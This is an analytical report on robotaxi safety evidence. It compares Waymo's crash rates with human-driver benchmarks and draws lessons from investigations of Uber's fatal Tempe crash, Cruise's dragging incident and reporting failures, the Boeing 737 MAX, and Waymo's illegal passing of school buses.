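Comparing crash rates requires counts of crashes and miles for both the driverless fleet and human drivers, and it is hard to count crashes the same way for both. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, calculated that test vehicles crashed about once every 42,000 miles, against once every 500,000 miles for ordinary cars. These rates differ by a factor of twelve but are not directly comparable, because California required test vehicle operators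 to report damage of any amount, while many drivers who scrape a bumper never tell the police. Researchers now concentrate on crashes that both groups report more reliably, such as those that injure someone or inflate an air bag.

Researchers comparing driverless fleets with human drivers also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Americans had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, but these involved 10.5 million vehicles, so the rate was 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi that collides with an ordinary car adds one vehicle to its fleet's count, so the fleet's rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure, as Waymo points out. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad relative to human drivers as it is.

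The human benchmark should also match the fleet's driving. Waymo starts with police records and mileage from the counties where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own vehicles drive most. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, which raises the human injury crash rate by almost half.

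### One ratio worked through

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most thorough independent study. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers finance, and the institute supported the study. They read the operators' accounts of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no well-known brand. They used this method instead of estimating how many crashes human drivers leave unreported.

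After the team removed duplicates, crashes on private property and other irrelevant cases, 736 crashes remained. They judged 159 of these to be possibly reportable, and 64 of the 159 involved driverless Waymo vehicles. The rates are:

- Waymo: 64 crashes in 49.957 million miles, or 1.28 per million.
- Human drivers in the same areas: 901,525 crashed vehicles in 221,992 million miles, or 4.06 per million.

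Dividing 1.28 by 4.06 gives a rate ratio of 0.32, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate. Chance could easily have made Waymo's count of 64 a little higher or lower. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately √(1/64 + 1/901,525), or 0.125. Multiplying and dividing the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.125) gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40, or a rate 60% to 75% lower. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's small count, so collecting more human data would barely narrow the interval.

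The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but 35% lower in San Francisco, where the same calculation gives a range from 4% to 56%. In Austin, Waymo had two crashes, almost exactly the number average drivers would have had over the same distance.

Waymo's vehicles rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended 40% less often, although the interval around that estimate just includes no difference. Three of their crashes involved cyclists, compared with about 2.5 for average drivers, but these numbers are too small to support any conclusion.

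Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" as a crash, although only 42% of the "maybe" reports and 68% of the definite ones showed police involvement, so any error probably overstated Waymo's crash count.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers have published a longer series. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than its human benchmark. The 80% figure is based on only a handful of Waymo crashes.

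After 56.7 million miles, there was enough data to compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers on 11 separate types of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) reports that the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 92% fewer involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. No type of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers.

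Waymo now updates the comparison on its website. The total distance covered rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of December 2025 to 271.3 million at the end of June 2026. Over those 271.3 million miles, Waymo's vehicles were in about 182 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of about 1,023. They were also in 82% fewer crashes that set off an air bag and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

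The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against 404 for the benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 for the benchmark, and crashes of this type now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's software cannot do much about a driver who runs into a stationary robotaxi, although the way the robotaxi brakes may matter.

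Waymo reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes in its March 2026 and June releases. Each release includes all the earlier miles, so the figure would change little even if recent performance had worsened. If the reduction had fallen to 77% over the last 50 million miles, the cumulative figure would have dropped by only about one percentage point. Waymo mostly pools its software versions because dividing the miles would weaken the statistics, but a regulator also needs to know how the current version performs.

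### Which human drivers

For San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes, while the IIHS figures imply 76%. The human benchmarks used for these estimates differ far more than the estimates themselves.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's vehicles, to June 2026 | Waymo's human benchmark | Human drivers in the IIHS study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
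| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |

Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure to only about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its vehicles use. Waymo's method is more relevant to those streets, but it requires more modelling.

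Comparing the first column with the last is a harsh test of Waymo, because its figures include slight injuries that an ordinary driver might never report, while the IIHS figures leave out unreported human crashes. Even so, Waymo's rate is 47% lower in San Francisco and 50% to 63% lower in the other three cities. The choice of benchmark therefore greatly affects the size of Waymo's advantage but does not eliminate it.

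### Insurance claims

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurance company Swiss Re led a study of Waymo's first 3.8 million driverless miles. Three of the study's six authors worked for Waymo. According to Waymo's summary, property-damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no bodily-injury claims.

A second study covered 25.3 million miles. Swiss Re and Waymo issued it as a joint report and presumably paid for it themselves, and four of its six authors worked for Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, gives the counts as nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, reductions of 88% and 92% relative to human drivers. Two injury claims, against roughly 25 for human drivers, are compatible with a true reduction anywhere from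 71% to 99%. Comparing Waymo only with recent car models, which have better safety features, changed the reductions only slightly, to 86% and 90%.

Other people filed these claims against the vehicle's insurance, so they cover only harm for which someone held the vehicle responsible. A robotaxi that stops abruptly and gets hit from behind might produce no such claim. The low number of claims is good evidence that Waymo's vehicles rarely cause crashes, but weaker evidence about how often people get hurt around them.

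### Comparing crash types without mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses a method that doesn't need mileage, so it can include companies that don't publish theirs. It compares the share of each crash type among driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with the shares in a national sample of police-reported crashes. This method cannot show how often a fleet crashes, because a fleet with ten times the human crash rate for every type would have the same shares as human drivers.

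A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the companies' written accounts into the government's crash types. Jang then tried five definitions of a crash serious enough to compare, some based on injuries, air bags and towing, and others on what a reasonable person would report to the police. Two differences held up under all five:

- Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, as in a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, had 23% to 46% of their share among human drivers.
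- Single-vehicle crashes had 19% to 56% of their human share.

Jang also found that driverless vehicles struck another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck from behind (95% interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. However, if driverless vehicles get hit more often because they brake abruptly, this ratio makes them look better than they are.

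In practice, the method adds little about companies other than Waymo, which accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, accounts for nearly all the rest. Without Waymo, the rear-end figure is 14 in 100, with an interval from 0 to 45. The comparison also ends before Tesla launched its robotaxis.

The language model chose the right crash type in 74% of the cases Jang could check. Jang could not directly check its coding of turns across another vehicle's path, but it would have had to miss more than half of those crashes to create the difference by itself. The model was much worse at recognising which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless vehicle did, but the model identified this correctly in only 7. The operators had written the accounts, and Jang concluded that the model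 tended to follow their framing, so Jang used the contact points for the rear-end result. A council that has only a company's account of a crash could also misjudge which vehicle struck the other.

Counting every tow as a sign of a serious crash also made reversing crashes look ten times as common as they were, because operators often tow a driverless vehicle that has only lost a sensor. The federal files contain 791 crashes in which only the driverless vehicle was towed, but 159 in which the other vehicle was.

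### Deaths

The IIHS data include 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have been in 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles to the end of 2024. Waymo had none, but average drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result.

Over 271 million miles, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes. Waymo's rates imply three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, against about 58 for its benchmark, but the company does not say how many of the three were fatal. If none were fatal, the evidence about deaths would be strong, because average drivers would have only about a 1-in-400 chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. If all three were fatal, average drivers would have about a 15% chance of having three or fewer. The count also leaves out crashes for which Waymo had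 not yet obtained a police report.

Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Its total is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed, but their figure assumes no deaths.

The evidence on serious injuries is much better. Three crashes against 58 imply a reduction of between 85% and 99%, and whatever prevents serious injuries probably prevents many deaths too. Waymo also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation deserves less weight than the road data because Waymo ran it itself.

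### Objections to the comparison

One worry is that Waymo supplies the data. The company replies that federal law requires it to report the crashes, and that it publishes the mileage and case lists so that others can repeat its calculations. The IIHS team chose its own cases and still found a large advantage for Waymo, but it relied on Waymo's mileage and on narratives that nearly all contained redactions. If Waymo's fleet were no better than average drivers, the company would have had to report about three times its true mileage to produce the IIHS result. That seems unlikely, though an audit of the mileage would be easy to require.

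Waymo may also drive on easier roads. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes injure fewer people. Waymo's weighting by location should correct for part of this. Neither study adjusts for time of day, because nobody publishes suitable mileage data for human drivers. This may make Waymo look worse than it should, since crash rates are higher late at night and a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' happened in the dark.

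Robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 vehicles had nobody aboard. Jang estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Waymo answers that air bags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in air-bag crashes is equally large. This is a good reply, but it also implies that the air-bag figure is a better measure of the driving than the injury figure.

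Critics also ask whether vehicles that sometimes need help from remote staff are really autonomous. Waymo's crash rate measures the service as it operates, including that help, and an outside audit found that its remote assistance followed industry best practice. A city mainly needs to know whether the service is safe, so this evidence is a fair response to the critics as long as remote staffing grows with the fleet.

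Teoh and colleagues say that beating average drivers, some of them drunk or distracted, does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo says that nobody knows how many miles careful and competent drivers cover, so it cannot calculate the crash rate that Britain's draft principles would call for. The missing mileage data is a real problem, but it leaves open whether driverless fleets would meet the British standard.

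More robotaxis could also increase traffic. At Waymo's crash rates, injury crashes would still fall overall if at least 18% of its miles replaced human driving. That threshold is low, even though empty trips and trips by passengers who would have taken the bus don't count toward it.

The most serious objection is that an average can hide a particular hazard. Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta after its vehicles had trouble with flooding, according to Claims Journal, and its vehicles have also failed to stop for school buses. If a vehicle blocks a fire engine, the crash rate does not change. Waymo's low crash rate does not refute any of these complaints, because vehicles that prevent hundreds of ordinary crashes can still be dangerous outside a school.

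### Tesla, Zoox and Chinese operators

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 possibly reportable crashes by the end of 2024 in the IIHS study. All the driverless crashes in that study involved Waymo or Cruise vehicles, so Zoox's apparently happened with a person aboard. Without suitable mileage data, nobody can say whether 10 is good or bad. The federal reports do not cover Chinese operators' driving in China, so these studies give no crash rate for them either.

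*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat and staff watching remotely. Many more Teslas use a supervised Level 2 system, in which the owner watches the road. Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone, whereas Waymo's also use radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers).

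A crash rate for supervised driving measures the software and the person together. In Waymo's early testing, from 2010 to 2016, its supervised cars drove 2.1 million miles and had 14 crashes, all of them the other driver's fault, according to *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis*. Waymo's simulations predicted seven more crashes if nobody had been able to take over, all caused by its own software. The supervised record therefore lacks the crashes that would have been most informative about the software. Owners of supervised cars can also switch the system off when the driving gets difficult, which removes some of the riskiest miles from the system's record.

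### Another city or another company

Waymo's expansion provides some evidence that a safety record can carry over to new cities. Its injury crash rate is below the human benchmark in all five areas where it publishes results, ranging from 65% lower in Los Angeles to 90% lower in San Francisco. In Atlanta, the newest area, the rate is 87% lower. But Waymo chose which cities to enter, and none of them gets much snow.

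An insurer has to set a price before driving begins in a new city, and Jang's pricing paper tests how far Waymo's record can help. It uses 648 crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 and an estimated 116 million miles. The overall rate was 5.6 crashes per million miles, ranging from 2.9 in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. These rates are much higher than injury rates because they include minor crashes, regardless of fault. Almost all the crashes involved software with the same version label, so the differences in rates are probably due more to the cities than to software updates.

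Insurers handle such differences with a credibility weight, Z, which is the weight that a city's own record deserves:

estimate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate.

Phoenix has tens of millions of miles, but its Z is 0.46, so its own data get less than half the weight. Its estimate is about 4.4. Austin has far fewer miles and a Z of only 0.12, so its estimate of 6.1 depends mostly on the other cities.

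Jang then predicted the crash rate in three new cities from their similarity to the existing four in roads, population and past crashes:

| City | Middle estimate, crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |

The three middle estimates are suspiciously low, at less than half the rate in Phoenix, which has the lowest rate of the existing cities. Jang's formula for a new city appears to omit the model's adjustment for software version, which would raise the estimates about sixfold for the version nearly all the vehicles used. The width of the intervals is more informative. For Miami, the highest plausible rate is about 250 times the lowest.

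Jang also tested the approach by predicting the rate in each of the four cities from the other three. Using one average rate for every city predicted badly. Allowing for differences between cities worked much better, but also measuring how similar the cities were did not clearly improve the predictions further. According to Jang's simulations, it would take about twelve cities to show reliably whether measuring similarity helps.

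A record is even less likely to carry over from one company to another. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Cruise's driverless vehicles crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, although both companies ran the same kind of service in San Francisco. The exact rates were uncertain because the two companies had driven under two million miles combined.

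The shuttle company therefore cannot use Waymo's results to support its own vehicle. The council could require the company to publish every crash, along with its monthly mileage broken down by route, software version and whether anyone was supervising. Teoh and colleagues recommend similar monthly mileage reports for the whole country.

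## What accident investigations found about the companies

The council could use monthly mileage and crash counts to work out how often a company's shuttles crash, but not why they crash or whether anyone had warned the managers. Accident investigators can often find out, because they can read software records, emails and training files that a company would never publish.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

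- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle. It later switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but never reached "pedestrian". At each switch it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road.
- **1.2 seconds:** The software registered that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking, so that false alarms would not cause violent stops.
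- **0.2 seconds:** The pause ended. The software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent a crash altogether, not to make one less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

The car, a Volvo, had factory-installed emergency braking. Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. The factory system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, which makes its system look better, but a British research centre that re-enacted the crash on a closed course also found that the factory system avoided the dummy or slowed the car considerably.

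The operator was the last safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and partly blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. It had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in under a year. Its self-driving division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

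This was hard to see from Uber's crash record. The company listed 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over the previous 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If every trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop, that is 560,000 miles without a death. By the 3/p rule, that mileage excludes only death rates more than about 490 times the American average.

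The BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* describes an email that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck operation, sent to senior executives five days before the crash. Miller wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that managers left incident logs unread for days or weeks. He recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85%. About 14 damaged cars in one month is hard to reconcile with the official list of 37 incidents in 18 months. Miller may have counted damage that happened under manual driving, or scrapes too small for the list. He had joined a competing start-up by the time the email leaked, but he wrote it before the crash, so hindsight could not have influenced it.

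Uber's conduct towards regulators was public knowledge. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company was running them without the required permit, according to DW's *Uber in SF squabble* (2016). KQED reported that a video showed one of the cars rolling through a red light. Uber moved its cars to Arizona, which did not require an application to test. In this case, an assessor would have learned more from the company's conduct than from its crash count. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for weak oversight before the crash and for not introducing a proper approval process afterwards.

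### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured. Cruise did not cause the crash, but the crash led to the company's downfall.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Cruise, the robotaxi's software tracked both the Nissan and the woman correctly, but misclassified the impact as a side collision. The robotaxi therefore pulled over, its set response to a minor crash, instead of making an emergency stop. Because of a map error, it also did not register that it was already in the outermost lane. Pulling over after a minor crash keeps the road clear for other traffic, including fire engines, but it is very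 dangerous when a person is under the car.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, mainly because it said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. The DMV said it had learned of it from another government agency. Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. According to the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October, including some of those who gave the briefings. The presenters planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

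Some evidence suggests that Cruise was confused rather than planning to conceal the dragging. It discussed the dragging fully with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments that same day, and NHTSA received the whole video within hours. The written reports are harder to excuse. Cruise sent NHTSA two reports that left out what happened after the first impact, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and meet with the agency every quarter.

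After interviewing 88 people and reviewing more than 205,000 documents, Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record to influence the agency's investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise paid a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024).

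The law firm's finding and the criminal admission can both be literally true, since the firm was weighing the evidence it had in January, much of it about spoken briefings, but they give very different impressions of Cruise. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM. It did not interview the regulators, could not establish which video the DMV had seen, and was not asked to assess the safety of the vehicles. A review that a company commissions can describe events frankly, as this one did, and still be unreliable evidence of the company's intent.

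Cruise's record before October 2023 was mixed. Its driverless cars had crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, though the data were limited, and one had driven into the back half of a long bus. In August 2023, the DMV told Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. These events gave reason to doubt the vehicles but did not show how the company would behave after a serious injury. Fortune (2024) notes that GM, Cruise's parent company, had largely let it run independently, so GM's long experience with regulators offered less protection than an outsider might have assumed.

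Cruise's two federal penalties totaled $2 million, but losing its permit and regulators' trust harmed the company far more. Its chief executive left, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing had one of the longest records in aviation when its 737 MAX entered service in 2017. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the model.

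Both aircraft had an automated flight control called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed its handling when the nose was high, and MCAS compensated by adjusting the tail to push the nose down. Each aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

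Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and correct it within seconds. The NTSB, which assisted the foreign investigations, noted in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this fault had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same fault the day before it crashed. That crew survived by switching off the motor that moves the tail, but the captain's written report, which could have warned the next crew, left out important details, including the use of that switch.

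Boeing also certified parts of its own aircraft. The FAA does not have enough specialists to check every detail of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf, a practice called delegated certification. These employees know the design far better than most officials could, but Boeing pays and promotes them, so they have a conflict of interest, as auditors do when their clients pay them.

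The Democratic majority on the House of Representatives' transportation committee published the harshest account in 2020. It found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Four Boeing employees with powers delegated by the FAA knew of this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who replied reported undue pressure. A panel of international regulators found that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of how MCAS worked. However, an advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged delegation basically sound. The evidence is compatible with both views, because delegates can be excellent at checking ordinary parts and still fail on a feature whose full disclosure would cost their employer money. Full disclosure of MCAS would have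 cost Boeing money because the company wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training.

Earlier 737s had a very low rate of fatal crashes, and the FAA approved the MAX as an amendment to a design first certified in the 1960s. But the older aircraft's record was not evidence that MCAS was safe, because none of them carried it. A part-by-part assessment like Cross and Vesely's for rockets would have counted that record as evidence for the fuselage but not for the new software. Boeing's own experience was even a reason to doubt the MAX's design, because the version of MCAS on its military tanker compared two sensors, while the MAX's relied on one.

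The MAX's own record was too short to establish that it was safe. The fleet had made somewhat more than half a million flights by the second crash. Half a million flights without a fatal crash would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below six per million flights, a limit far too high for an airliner. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the fault wasn't fixed. It issued a warning about the fault and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

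In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots. Prosecutors said in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud, but a judge dismissed the case at their request in November 2025.

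In December 2020, Congress changed the rules for delegating FAA work to manufacturers. The FAA must now approve the company employees who act for it, and the company faces penalties if its managers interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose information about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must check the assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates work on a new critical feature. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the same law found that managers in Boeing's reorganised unit had fewer opportunities to retaliate against employees acting for the FAA, but could still do so through pay and layoffs.

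In 2019 the FAA also took back a more routine task, the final sign-off of each new MAX. In September 2025 it began sharing this task with Boeing again, in alternating weeks. That seems sensible, since the FAA can compare Boeing's weeks with its own. This arrangement would not have caught the MCAS fault, however, because the fault was in the approved design, which every MAX matched.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

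American drivers must usually stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began stopping for these buses and then driving on too early. Nobody has reported a collision in these cases, and Waymo's vehicles have injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers.

The cause was an interaction between a software update and an older feature. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that its vehicles were already designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. After the change, a robotaxi waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off. The release had reached most of the fleet by mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September.

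Waymo deployed a repair between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault. Its safety committee decided on the repair less than six weeks after the first known case. A maker of ordinary cars would probably have been slower, since Waymo owned every affected vehicle and did not have to wait for customers to bring them in.

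The violations continued. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), states that five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop. The repair described in the recall could not have prevented this violation, because the software had stopped the car and a person gave the wrong answer. An outside audit found that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry best practice, but a general finding about a process guarantees little about any single answer.

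On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging if true, but cars are cited only when a police officer or camera catches them.

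News reports of the investigation mention 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo, already included the Austin figure on 24 November 2025, one week after Waymo finished updating the fleet, so that figure is not a count of failures since the repair. Topka also asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at the times when children were boarding and leaving buses, as the school district had requested.

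Outsiders noticed early that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses. An Atlanta television station broadcast a video in September 2025, and WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* says that NHTSA opened its original investigation in response to a media report. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars. Federal crash reports would not have revealed the problem because they leave out near misses.

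A crash rate would not have revealed the illegal passes either. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, or some 18 million between mid-September and mid-November. At its long-term rate, it would have had about 12 injury crashes over that distance. If one in every 100 illegal passes injured a child, the 25 passes recorded in Austin and Atlanta would add an expected 0.25 injuries. That increase of about 2% would be too small to distinguish from normal monthly variation, though parents in Austin would reasonably care about it.

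Illegal passes should also be measured per stopped school bus encountered, rather than per mile, and compared with the rate for human drivers. Waymo's safety board considered human violation rates before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives no figures. The five human drivers in Austin suggest that Waymo might not compare badly. Still, a fault in a Waymo software release can affect thousands of cars within weeks, far more than one bad human driver could.

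When NHTSA opened the original case, it reasoned that the incident in the video was probably not the only one, because Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles. A long record usually reassures people about a company, but after one clear failure it can also indicate how many others have gone unseen.

### What the companies knew and what they told

| Case | Warning sign | Who knew | What outsiders exposed |
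|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Frequent damage to test cars | Senior executives | Disabled braking, unsupervised operators |
| Cruise, 2023 | Crashes with a bus and a fire engine | Regulators and the public | Omission of the dragging |
| Boeing, 2018–19 | Slow response in a simulator test | Boeing staff, including FAA delegates | Dependence on one sensor, deception about MCAS |
| Waymo, 2025–26 | More illegal passes of school buses | Waymo, from September or October 2025 | The violations, and their return after the repair |

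The companies' earlier safety records ranged from thin to excellent, but none showed the fault that was later found. Three of the faults involved a feature that engineers had added for a good reason. Uber's pause prevented needless hard braking, Cruise's manoeuvre cleared the road, and Waymo's vehicles were supposed to make way for buses. An assessor might therefore ask what would happen if each such feature operated at the wrong moment. Boeing did ask this about MCAS, but relied on optimistic assumptions about how pilots would respond.

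The companies differed much more in candour than in their technical failures. Boeing and Cruise both admitted deceiving a federal agency, through their staff or their reports. Uber ignored an internal warning but gave the NTSB comprehensive data after the crash. According to NHTSA, Waymo notified it the same day that one of the company's cars struck a child near a school in January 2026. Waymo has been less forthcoming about how often its cars pass school buses, though no rule required it to publish that.

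A company's candour about past incidents is the most useful part of its record for assessing a new product. A new shuttle may share no software with the old one, but the same managers will probably decide what to tell the council after a crash. An assessor can test candour by comparing the company's first account of an incident with what investigators later established, although first accounts are always incomplete, so the test is imperfect. Cruise's employees did not yet know about the dragging when they issued their first statement to the press, but their failure to correct it once they knew is damaging evidence.

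### The limits of four bad cases

A single investigation can prove that a failure mechanism exists. The Tempe investigation, for example, showed that a company's rule against phones does not ensure that a test driver is a sufficient safeguard. Investigators also find evidence that crash statistics don't contain, such as the 2012 simulator session or the number of Cruise employees who knew about the dragging.

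Accident investigations cannot show how often companies make the same mistakes without a disaster. Investigators mostly open cases after a death or a scandal, so if a company switched off a car's factory-installed braking system and had no accident, there would be no NTSB report about it.

Miller's email is hard to interpret because its value as a warning sign depends on how many developers without disasters have similar emails. Suppose that 5% of developers will have a disaster, and that at each of those developers an employee has sent a warning like his. If half of the other developers also have such an email, finding one raises a developer's estimated chance of disaster from 5% to just under 10%. If only one in twenty of the others has one, the estimate rises to 51%. Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth, because nobody searches the files of companies that have had no disaster.

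Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who have been told how an event ended rate that ending as more predictable than people who have not. Investigators of a fatal crash know which email to look for among thousands, and a decision that seemed an ordinary compromise at the time, such as moving from two operators to one, looks reckless afterwards. Findings such as "inadequate safety culture" are particularly prone to this bias, since almost any organisation looks careless after a serious accident. Findings based on documents written before the event, or on physical facts such as the disabled brakes, deserve more weight.

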